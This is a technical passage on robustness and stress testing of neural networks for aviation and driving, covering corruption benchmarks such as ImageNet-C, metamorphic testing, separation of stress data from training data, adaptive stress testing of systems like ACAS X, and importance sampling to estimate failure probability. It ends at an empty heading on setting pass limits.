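Testers should also alter the image at the point where the real disturbance would enter, which for most conditions is before any pre-processing. The runway network's pre-processing replaces each box of 256 pixels with the average of its 16 brightest, then shifts the whole image to a fixed average brightness. Suppose that tarmac has a brightness of 0.4 and paint 0.8, and that low light adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a box of plain tarmac, the 16 brightest pixels are the ones with the most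 positive noise, so their average is about 0.6. A box containing 16 pixels of painted line stays near 0.8, so the noise halves the contrast between line and tarmac from 0.4 to 0.2. Adding the same noise to the finished 8 by 16 image would leave the average contrast unchanged and make the test much too easy. Brightening the finished image would instead make the test too hard, because the shift to a fixed average brightness cancels any uniform brightening of the camera image unless some pixels reach the maximum.

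Generative models, which are neural networks trained to produce images, can redraw a clear scene as a foggy or wet one. The results often look more convincing than a formula's because the model can also dim the lights and add reflections. But the model may also move the runway markings. If the camera's field of view is 60° across 256 pixels, moving the centreline sideways by 4 pixels near the middle of the image changes the apparent heading by about 1°. The label would be wrong by that amount, and the tester would blame the network under test. To guard against this, a team can compare the markings' positions before and after the change and discard any image in which they moved. Severity is also hard to control, because asking for "a visibility of 400 metres" does not set the amount of fog.

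### ImageNet-C and its error measure

The best-known set of altered images is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it, applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
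| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type of alteration has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. The program adds random variation where possible, so no two photographs have the same fog.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an early image classifier. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

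$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 65%, 70%, 80% and 85%. The sums are 215 and 360, so the network's corruption error for fog is 215/360, or about 60%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 types, as a percentage.

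A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted images before dividing. If the clean error is 24% for the network in this example and 43.5% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (215 − 120) / (360 − 217.5), or 67%. The network makes 60% as many errors as AlexNet in fog, but its increase in error from clean images to foggy ones is 67% as large as AlexNet's.

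AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, and in 2019 ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7. ResNet-50's clean error was 23.9%, little more than half of AlexNet's. Error had thus fallen much faster on clean images than on corrupted ones, and by the relative measure the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet.

Scores have since improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image model of that name and reports that it scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. If this is an mCE, as is usual for the benchmark, it is about a quarter of ResNet-50's. The paper also reports 22.7 for PEcore and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, although SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on ordinary images (89.1% against 88.4%). Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone tests in dust showed that such results do not carry over to every task.

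The mCE is better suited to comparing networks than to making decisions about a particular aircraft, because it gives JPEG compression the same weight as fog regardless of the conditions the camera will operate in. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes a simpler score for a single condition, the accuracy on altered data divided by the accuracy on clean data. The classifier in the first section's example was 40% accurate in fog and 99.5% accurate in clear weather, so it would score 0.40.

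### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between a model's outputs on two related inputs, so testers can use it without knowing the right answer for either. If $T$ is a change to the input $x$, and $g$ is the change that should follow in the output, the test is whether

$$f(T(x)) \approx g(f(x))$$

In the simplest case, which includes the contrastive evaluations described earlier, the output should not change. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, on this idea. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes slightly at each step, for example by sliding one pixel to the side. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the network changes its answer. If a network changes its answer at three of the 30 steps in a 31-frame sequence, its flip probability on that sequence is 10%.

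For the runway network, suppose the camera looks straight ahead, is level and has a 60° field of view across 256 pixels. A bent mount then tilts it sideways by 1°, which testers can imitate by rotating the full-size image by 1° about its centre. The aircraft has not moved, so neither the heading angle $\theta$ nor the crosstrack position $d$ should change.

There is good reason to expect the network to fail this test. The slant of the centreline in the image depends on the ratio of the camera's sideways distance from the line to its height. For a camera 3 metres above the ground and 5 metres to the right of the line, the line slants by about 59° from the vertical. If the network uses the slant to work out the aircraft's position, an extra 1° of tilt looks like an extra 0.2 metres of offset. The pre-processing makes this mistake more likely by cropping out the sky, including the horizon that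 could reveal the tilt.

Other changes should alter the output by a known amount. When an aircraft turns 2° to the right, the view near the middle of the image moves about 8 pixels to the left. Testers can shift the image 8 pixels to the left and expect $\theta$ to rise by 2°, counting right turns as positive, while $d$ stays the same. An exact version also stretches the image slightly towards its edges. If the network gives $\theta = -0.4°$ for the original image and 0.9° for the shifted one, $\theta$ has risen by only 1.3°, which is 0.7° less than it should have.

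| Change to the image | Expected heading | Expected offset |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 1° about the centre | Same | Same |
| Shift the view 8 pixels to the left | 2° higher | Same |
| Add fog or lens dirt | Same | Same |
| Mirror left to right, nose camera | Opposite sign | Opposite sign |

The last relation does not hold for a single wing camera, because mirroring an image from the right wing gives the view from the left wing. Testers can instead compare the right-wing network's output on the original image with the left-wing network's output on the mirrored one.

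Testers must also decide whether a relation applies to the network or to the whole system. If the camera mount turns 2° to the right while the aircraft keeps straight, the camera records the same shifted view as it would if the aircraft had turned, so the network should still report a heading 2° higher. The network would pass the metamorphic test, but the aircraft would receive a heading that was wrong by 2°.

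These tests save effort because they work on unlabelled recordings, but they can miss some faults. A network that always outputs a heading of zero passes every test in which the heading should stay the same, though it fails the one in which it should change by 2°. Altering the recordings can also introduce artefacts. Rotating an image leaves empty corners that a real camera would never produce, so testers should rotate a larger image and then crop it.

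The relations can also come from physics. For example, a model that predicts fuel use should not predict less fuel for a heavier aircraft, all else being equal. Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022), in *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, search for inputs on which a learned model of aircraft performance behaves inconsistently with physics. The search stays within foreseeable operating conditions, despite the word "adversarial" in the title.

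### Comparing synthetic images with real ones

The most direct check of realism is to see whether models that do badly on synthetic fog also do badly in real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this for driving in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested many models trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They scored each model on Cityscapes images with the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. The square of this correlation is the share of the variation between models in the real condition that the synthetic scores account for.

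| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are generally a reliable proxy for real conditions. That seems too strong for a team that needs to know how its model performs in fog, since a model's score in synthetic fog was a poor predictor of its score in real fog. This may be partly because the synthetic fog lacks distance information. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

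Even a perfect correlation would show only that the synthetic test ranks models correctly. If every model lost 5 points in synthetic fog and 30 in real fog, the correlation could still be 1, but a team relying on the synthetic result would greatly underestimate the danger. The team therefore also needs to compare the size of the drop, using its own model and real images from its own camera.

A more demanding comparison looks at which images the model gets wrong. Suppose a team has 100 views of a runway in real fog and has made a synthetic foggy version of each from a clear photograph of the same view. The network fails on 20 of the real images and 20 of the synthetic ones, so the failure rates match exactly. If the failures were unrelated, the two results would agree on 68 views by chance, with both wrong on 4 and both right on 64. Error consistency measures agreement beyond chance:

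$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If 15 of the failures fall on the same views, the results agree on 90 views and $\kappa$ is 0.69. If only 4 do, $\kappa$ is 0, and the synthetic fog is probably making the task hard in a different way from real fog.

The team can also compare the images without using the model under test. It might measure contrast, sharpness and colour in both sets, or pass them through another network and compare the features it extracts. A common measure for comparing features is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when the features of both sets have the same averages and spread. FID works best as a warning, because a large distance shows that something differs, but a small one does not guarantee that the tested network will respond to both sets in the same way.

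Expert reviewers are good at finding flaws that no formula measures, such as hard shadows under a cloudy sky or dry tarmac in heavy rain. A team might show pilots shuffled real and synthetic images and ask them to estimate the visibility in each. However, reviewers should not reject an image just because it looks artificial. The synthetic snow in the driving study looked different from real snow to a human observer, yet it best predicted the models' real performance.

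### Models that have trained on the test corruptions

Developers often add altered copies of images to the training set, a technique called data augmentation. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant way to make networks more robust. But if the alterations resemble those in the stress test, the network may pass without being robust to anything else. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on their corruptions, citing earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not help enough with other kinds.

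Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that leaving the exact test corruptions out of training does not solve the problem. In one experiment, they trained several networks without motion blur and then tested them on it. Networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted or rotated images did much better than one trained on clean images, because overlaid copies look similar to blur. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than the one trained on clean images.

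They then built 30 new corruptions and chose the 10 least like those in ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty about the same for a network with ordinary training. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks, in percent, and the improvement over ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
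| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, score equally well on ImageNet-C. When Mintun and colleagues tested both on new corruptions, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage and Patch Gaussian lost almost all of it. The new corruptions were probably not just harder, because five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, as developers do with images.

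Newer models have the same problem on a larger scale because they train on enormous collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection and easily found images with noise, blur, bad weather and compression like those in ImageNet-C. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model has seen these corruptions before. Li, Klein and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. The new set was less similar to the web images, with an FID of about 70 compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

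They also trained a large model on more than 336,000 images with exactly these distortions. Its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, and on images broken into vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. They did this to check that the task was solvable, but the result also shows how much a model can gain from training on the distortions used in the test.

In the same study, the best models that were not trained on the distortions matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, so their robustness cannot come only from having seen the test conditions. But mosaics are not a foreseeable operating condition, and Li and colleagues did not test whether success on them predicts success in conditions such as glare from a wet runway. Distortions like mosaics are most useful to a stress tester as a quick check for whether a model is robust only to familiar corruptions.

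### Keeping stress data separate

Developers must not use the final stress data to train, tune or choose the model. For the runway system, Paul and colleagues require one set of data for development and another, logically independent set for qualification, with no sharing between them. If developers know the qualification data, they may produce a network that does well only on those images. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) says that an independent party should ideally collect the certification data. At least, the images should come from different flights, and it should be possible to verify that none of them were used in training.

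Shuffling images and dividing them at random only weakly separates training data from test data. Dmitriev and colleagues split their simulated images this way, so views of the same sign could have ended up in both sets. They also tested the network on their real images and then trained it further on them, so those images could no longer provide an independent test. A foggy copy of a training image still shows a scene that the network has learned, so testers should add corruptions only to images that the developers have never used.

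Keeping known conditions out of training appears to conflict with Paul and colleagues' earlier requirement that the training data include all known non-adversarial variations. A team can meet that requirement and still keep the training and test sources separate, for example by training on fog from a corruption program and testing on recordings of real fog from other airports. Good results would then be evidence that the network handles fog itself, not just one program's version of it.

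The team can train a trial network without examples of one known condition, such as glare, and then test it on that condition. This shows how well the training method prepares a network for conditions that nobody has listed, but it does not measure the network that the team will install.

Keeping stress data separate from training data is hardest when the team starts from a model that somebody else trained on web data, because that data may include cockpit videos. The safest stress data for such a model are recordings that the team made after the model's training ended and has never published. Once developers have studied a failure on a stress image and retrained the network to correct it, that image becomes development data, and the next final test needs new images.

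## Searching for the most likely failures

Testers choose the images in a test set in advance, but once a network steers an aircraft, its outputs affect the camera's next image. If the runway network's estimate of the offset is wrong by half a metre, the aircraft turns slightly and the next image shows the runway from a new position. Errors that are harmless one at a time can add up over several seconds and carry the aircraft off the runway. A fixed list of tests will usually miss such a failure because there are far too many possible sequences of disturbances to list. If one of five disturbances can occur in each of 50 seconds, there are $5^{50}$ sequences, or about $9 \times 10^{34}$.

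Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that likelihood matters because a tester can make almost any system fail, for example by having an oncoming car swerve across the road too late for anyone to avoid it. Engineers learn more from the failures most likely to happen.

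### How AST works

AST needs four things:

1. **A simulator.** It contains the system under test and its surroundings, moves forward in time steps, and can restart from the same point.
2. **A disturbance model.** This gives the probability of each disturbance at each step, such as a gust of a certain strength or an error in a sensor reading.
3. **A failure event.** The tester defines it exactly, for instance as landing more than 4 metres from the centreline. A miss distance, which measures how close a run came to failure, is optional but speeds up the search greatly.
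4. **A search program.** It chooses the disturbances, runs the simulator to the end, receives a score called the reward, and uses the score to choose better disturbances in later runs.

In Lee and colleagues' version, the reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

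where $R_E$ is a bonus, $d$ is the miss distance and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x$ when the simulator is in state $s$. The program adds up the rewards over the run. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the most likely disturbances gets the highest total.

### A landing with four gusts

Suppose a gust pushes an aircraft sideways in each of the last four seconds before it lands. The pushes are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. Between gusts, the autopilot removes a quarter of the aircraft's offset from the centreline. A landing 4 metres or more from the centreline is a failure.

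The log-likelihood of a push of $x$ standard deviations is $-x^2/2$, plus a constant that is the same for every gust and cancels when comparing paths of equal length. One 4-metre gust in the last second, after three seconds of calm, causes a failure with a log-likelihood of −8. Four gusts of 1.5 metres in the same direction bring the offset to 1.5, 2.6, 3.5 and finally 4.1 metres. Each contributes −1.125, for a total of −4.5. The second path's log-likelihood is 3.5 higher, so its probability density is $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, times that of the first, and it is the one to fix first.

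The table shows the total rewards with a bonus of 100 for failure.

| Gusts (m) | Final offset (m) | Log-likelihood | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.7 | −2 | −1.3 | −3.3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4.0 | −8 | 100 | 92 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.1 | −4.5 | 100 | 95.5 |
| 0.83, 1.10, 1.46, 1.95 | 4.0 | −3.9 | 100 | 96.1 |

The last row is close to the most likely failure. Its gusts grow because the autopilot has more time to correct the early ones. The bonus has to be large because, without it, a calm landing (−4) would score higher than a failure caused by four moderate gusts (−4.5). In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) get the same effect by replacing the bonus with a heavy penalty for runs that end without a failure.

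A tester who tried one gust at a time would find that only a gust of at least 4 metres causes a failure. The chance of a gust that strong in the last second is about 1 in 16,000. But the chance of landing at least 4 metres off, on either side, is about 1 in 190, because moderate gusts can add up in many ways.

### How the program searches

The simplest approach is Monte Carlo testing, which draws disturbances at random from the disturbance model until a failure occurs. This works for the four gusts but is impractical when failures are very rare.

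Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of a tree is a possible disturbance. The program follows promising branches, adds a new one, completes the run with random disturbances, and uses the total reward to update every branch it passed through. At each fork, it picks the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average reward so far, $N$ is the number of visits to the fork, $n$ is the number of times the program has taken that branch, and $c$ sets how much it explores. With $c = 100$ and 100 visits, a branch taken 20 times gets 48 extra points, and one taken twice gets 152. This keeps the program from settling too early on the first failure it finds.

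Many simulators hide their internal state, so the program cannot choose a gust directly. It can instead set the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds produce the same run, so engineers can replay a failure.

Deep reinforcement learning is an alternative to tree search. It trains a neural network to choose a disturbance for any state of the simulator. This usually takes longer, but the trained network also works from new starting points.

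### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied AST to ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. ACAS X, the planned replacement for an older system called TCAS, instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers had the prototype only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

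The starting positions of the two aircraft came from a statistical model of US radar data. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots always obeyed instructions, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, whereas Monte Carlo testing with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. The pilot then obeyed an instruction to climb, which by then brought the aircraft closer together.

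The 18% is not a collision rate. In a separate simulation, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in only 0.017% of about six million encounters. Many of the failures would also be rarer in practice than in the simulator. Some involved a pilot suddenly accelerating towards another aircraft, but the simulator did not include the early traffic alerts that make pilots less likely to do so.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. Some came from a weakness in the design. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, and in rare cases each received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The search found it without any information about how the aircraft coordinated, which is good evidence that the method can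 find real design faults.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other succeeded. For each case, they searched from 2,700 starting positions, and found 10 where only ACAS X failed and 22 where only TCAS did. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerts later than TCAS, which also reduces unnecessary alerts. The same comparison could show whether a retrained network has weaknesses that the previous version did not.

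### A flight-management system

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by Stanford, NASA and GE, tested a GE product under development that calculates an aircraft's path from a flight plan. The product's developers wanted to find errors that requirements-based tests had not covered.

The component processes a whole flight plan at once, so there is no sequence of steps to disturb. Moss and colleagues instead treated each waypoint as a step. At each one, the search set the distance and direction to the next waypoint and the wind there. A plan had up to 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the component ran only when the plan was complete. They counted a turn as a failure if its reported length differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius. The reward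 was also higher for larger errors.

They compared AST with Monte Carlo testing, with routes from a real navigation database, and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the random sampling towards the runs that came closest to failure. Each method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the database | 0 | – |
| Monte Carlo | 5 | Run 128 |
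| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| AST | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The 4,394 failures represent fewer distinct faults, because many came from two identical waypoints in a row and some differed only slightly from each other. Of the three search methods, only AST also found failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the calculated turn continued for about 3 nautical miles beyond its proper end. Monte Carlo testing had already shown that the component could fail, so the main benefit of AST here was finding this wider range of causes. Moss and colleagues note that engineers would still have to run each failure through the full flight-management system to find out whether it affects the aircraft.

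### Steering from camera images

AST becomes harder to use when the disturbance is a change to an image, because every pixel adds another quantity to search. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) found a way to avoid this problem for a small network much like the runway network described earlier. The network steered a simulated Cessna moving at 5 metres per second, using the same kind of 8 by 16 images.

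In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. For the stress test, the search chose only how strongly to disturb each image and whether to push the steering left or right. The verification tool Marabou then calculated which pixel changes of that strength would have the largest effect. An offset of more than 10 metres counted as a failure.

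When no pixel could change by more than 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure. At a limit of 0.04, steadily pushing the aircraft to the left was enough to cause one. At 0.035, a steady push no longer worked, but turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left did. When the search could also use weaker disturbances, the aircraft swung from side to side until it left the taxiway. Testing single images could not have revealed either of the last two failures.

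These pixel changes are adversarial inputs, because a program chose them to mislead this particular network. The published log-likelihoods imply that the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so the most likely failure needed 11 four-sigma disturbances in a row, which is far too unlikely to worry about as natural noise. The failure is more useful for revealing its cause, which is that the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues repeated the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap. A follow-up test could use worn or missing dashes, which are foreseeable conditions.

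### NASA's AdaStress

NASA's Ames Research Center maintains AdaStress, an open-source Julia package for AST. According to its documentation on JuliaHub, the user supplies a simulator with random variables, a failure criterion and preferably a measure of the distance to failure. In black-box mode, AdaStress controls only the random seeds. In grey-box mode, it can also choose the disturbances directly, which allows a wider choice of search algorithms. According to NASA's Software Engineering Handbook, AdaStress can also use decision trees to find patterns that explain a group of failures. This helps when a search returns thousands of similar runs.

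*Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, by Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, tested a version of ACAS X for small drones. Deep reinforcement learning performed significantly better than tree search on this task. Agogino's slides report that AdaStress found previously unknown failure conditions in a case study of the system. Lipkis and colleagues also advise against steering the search by hand towards expected failures. Doing so can make Monte Carlo testing more productive, but independent testing is meant to find problems that nobody expected.

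### A commercial self-driving truck

Until recently, most vehicle tests of these searches used simple driving models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In the simulation, a vehicle moved into the lane ahead of the truck while the search added errors to its perceived position.

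They compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data, which here are sequences of position errors. The program keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the truck closest to a collision, retrains the model on them and repeats.

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average log-likelihood of collisions | Computing cost per collision |
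|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

AST needed much less computation per collision, but its collisions followed one similar pattern and had a far lower log-likelihood. AST is meant to find the most likely failure, and it evidently did not do so in this test. The diffusion model found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and much more plausible. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the collision. The other five were failures of the planner.

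The AST failures were still useful for diagnosis. The researchers looked for common patterns in 300 of them and concluded that errors in the distance ahead mattered more than sideways errors. When they changed the cut-in distance by 5 metres in either direction, the trained search still caused a collision in every run, so the weakness was not specific to one exact scenario.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, using failures from Monte Carlo simulation as the reference. The cross-entropy method produced too many unlikely failures, while the failures generated by the diffusion model were closer to the true distribution. However, diffusion models can concentrate on one kind of failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), cars approached an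 intersection from different directions, and failures from one direction soon dominated the training data, so the researchers had to train a separate model for each scenario.

### From a likely failure to a failure probability

Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure is useful partly because no other failure is more likely. That is true of single paths, but an engineer needs the total probability of all the paths that lead to failure. In the gust example, the most likely failure path has an extremely small chance of occurring exactly, but a huge number of similar paths also lead to failure.

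Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake a tiny density for a tiny risk. Comparing densities can also mislead when failures have different numbers of steps, because the order can depend on the unit of measurement. In Julian and colleagues' results, with disturbances measured in standard deviations, a failure with 11 strong disturbances has a log-likelihood of −98 and one with 26 weaker disturbances has −126. Measuring them in pixel brightness instead adds about 4.6 per step, which changes the totals to −47 and −6 and reverses the order. If the shorter path is extended with undisturbed steps until both have the same length, the 11-step failure is more likely in either unit.

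Importance sampling turns the result of a search into a probability. The tester runs the simulator with disturbances from a new distribution $q$, under which failures are common, and then corrects for having made them common:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the original disturbance model. A failure that is 500 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$ counts as 1/500 of a failure.

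In the landing example, the tester can centre the gusts on the most likely failure, so that about half the landings end 4 metres or more to the right. In 1,000 landings, the weights of the roughly 500 failures add up to about 2.6, and dividing by 1,000 gives a failure probability of 0.0026. To estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%, importance sampling needs about 320 landings, while Monte Carlo testing needs about 38,000.

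The estimate covers only landings to the right. Just as many failures lie to the left, so a tester whose search found only one side would report half the true probability. Lipkis and Agogino also find that estimates tend to be too low when the search has missed failures or has not finished learning.

They tested their method on a simulated aircraft that drifts in gusty wind and makes no corrections, so they could calculate the exact failure probability, $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$. Monte Carlo testing would need more than a trillion landings, on average, to see one failure. They trained a search on 25,000 landings and then ran 10 million more with shifted gusts. At each step, they left the gust unshifted with 5% probability, which keeps any single run from getting a very large weight. The estimate was $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, which is 19% too low, but its standard error was $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$,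 so a range of three standard errors around it includes zero. The method therefore gave the right order of magnitude but not a precise value, even for a very simple system.

More recent work tries to make such estimates more rigorous. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error stays within a stated limit, with a stated confidence, after a finite number of runs. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) shows mathematically that guiding a diffusion model towards failures is a form of importance sampling. This could help with systems for which testers can't write down the probability of each disturbance, which the classical method requires.

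### What the results can count for in certification

Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software*, examine how manufacturers could use AST to produce certification evidence. They conclude that AST is useful for finding errors in complex airborne software and appears to align with both DO-178C and the Overarching Properties. They particularly recommend testing the integrated system, because components that behave safely on their own may fail together.

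"Appears to align" is a cautious conclusion, and Moss and colleagues describe AST only as confidence testing during development, in addition to requirements-based tests. A failure that engineers can replay is clear evidence of a problem. Under the Overarching Properties, AST results probably fit best as evidence about Correctness, but how much they support it depends on whether the disturbance model represents the foreseeable operating conditions.

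### Errors in the disturbance model

A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce, so the realism checks from the previous section apply here too. The disturbance model is another source of error because it determines which failures look likely.

In the landing example, reducing the standard deviation of the gusts from 1 metre to 0.8 makes a failure about 11 times less likely. The assumption that gusts are independent can matter even more. If the wind pushed equally hard in the same direction for all four seconds, the chance of failure would rise from about 0.5% to 14%. Real wind lies between these cases, so a team that has measured the strength of gusts but not how long they last could misestimate the chance of failure by a factor of more than ten.

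Warner and colleagues avoided measuring the truck's real sensor errors by treating their noise model as an upper bound. They argue that if a sensor meets the specification, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This argument is reasonable for the size of the errors but less so for their timing. Their model adds new noise at every step, whereas a real sensor may report a position slightly off in the same direction for several seconds. A team can include such errors by adding a constant offset to the disturbance model.

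### When the search keeps finding the same failure

Lipkis and Agogino explain that AST's reward leads the search to find the same failure repeatedly. With enough training, the best results all become small variations on the most likely failure, whichever search algorithm the team uses. To find other failures, a team can start the search from many different positions, as Lee and colleagues did, or add a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones. It can also fix the first failure and search again, but fixing a neural network means retraining it, and the new version may have different weaknesses. The team should report the number of distinct causes as well as the number of failing runs.

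### When the search finds nothing

In the two-aircraft study, the search found no near-collision from 82 of the 100 starting positions. Lee and colleagues say that either no near-collision was possible from those positions or the search missed one.

The second possibility is serious because small changes to a search can have a large effect. In Warner and colleagues' trials, AST caused a collision in 96% of runs with one learning rate, the setting that controls how fast the search program learns, but in only 3% when the rate was about three times higher or six times lower. Julian and colleagues' search caused failures with pixel changes of up to 0.035, but when they replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random changes, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline. A team that tried only the random search might have concluded that the network could tolerate such changes.

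Monte Carlo testing is worse than AST at finding failures but more informative when it finds none. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, so by the $3/n$ rule used earlier for dust storms, the collision rate in that scenario is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, provided the noise model is right. An AST search of the same length that finds no failures gives no such limit, because its runs are not independent samples from the disturbance model. A team should therefore do both and keep the random runs separate from the search runs.

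The team can also test its search by running it on a version of the system with a known fault. For the runway network, the fault could be a steering error that appears only after three seconds of glare. If the search misses it, the team has little reason to trust the search when it finds no failures in the real system. Finding it makes such a result more credible, though only for faults that are about as easy to find. Ruling out every failure would take a formal proof, and even that would cover only the system and surroundings as the engineers modelled them.

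## Deciding whether the model has passed

A stress test produces error rates, average errors and failing runs, but a team needs thresholds to decide whether the model has passed. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods requires teams to set these thresholds before the assessment, justify them in writing and judge each part of the domain against its own threshold. Setting thresholds in advance, like fixing the frequency cut-off in advance, helps prevent teams from choosing them to suit the results.

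### Setting the limits

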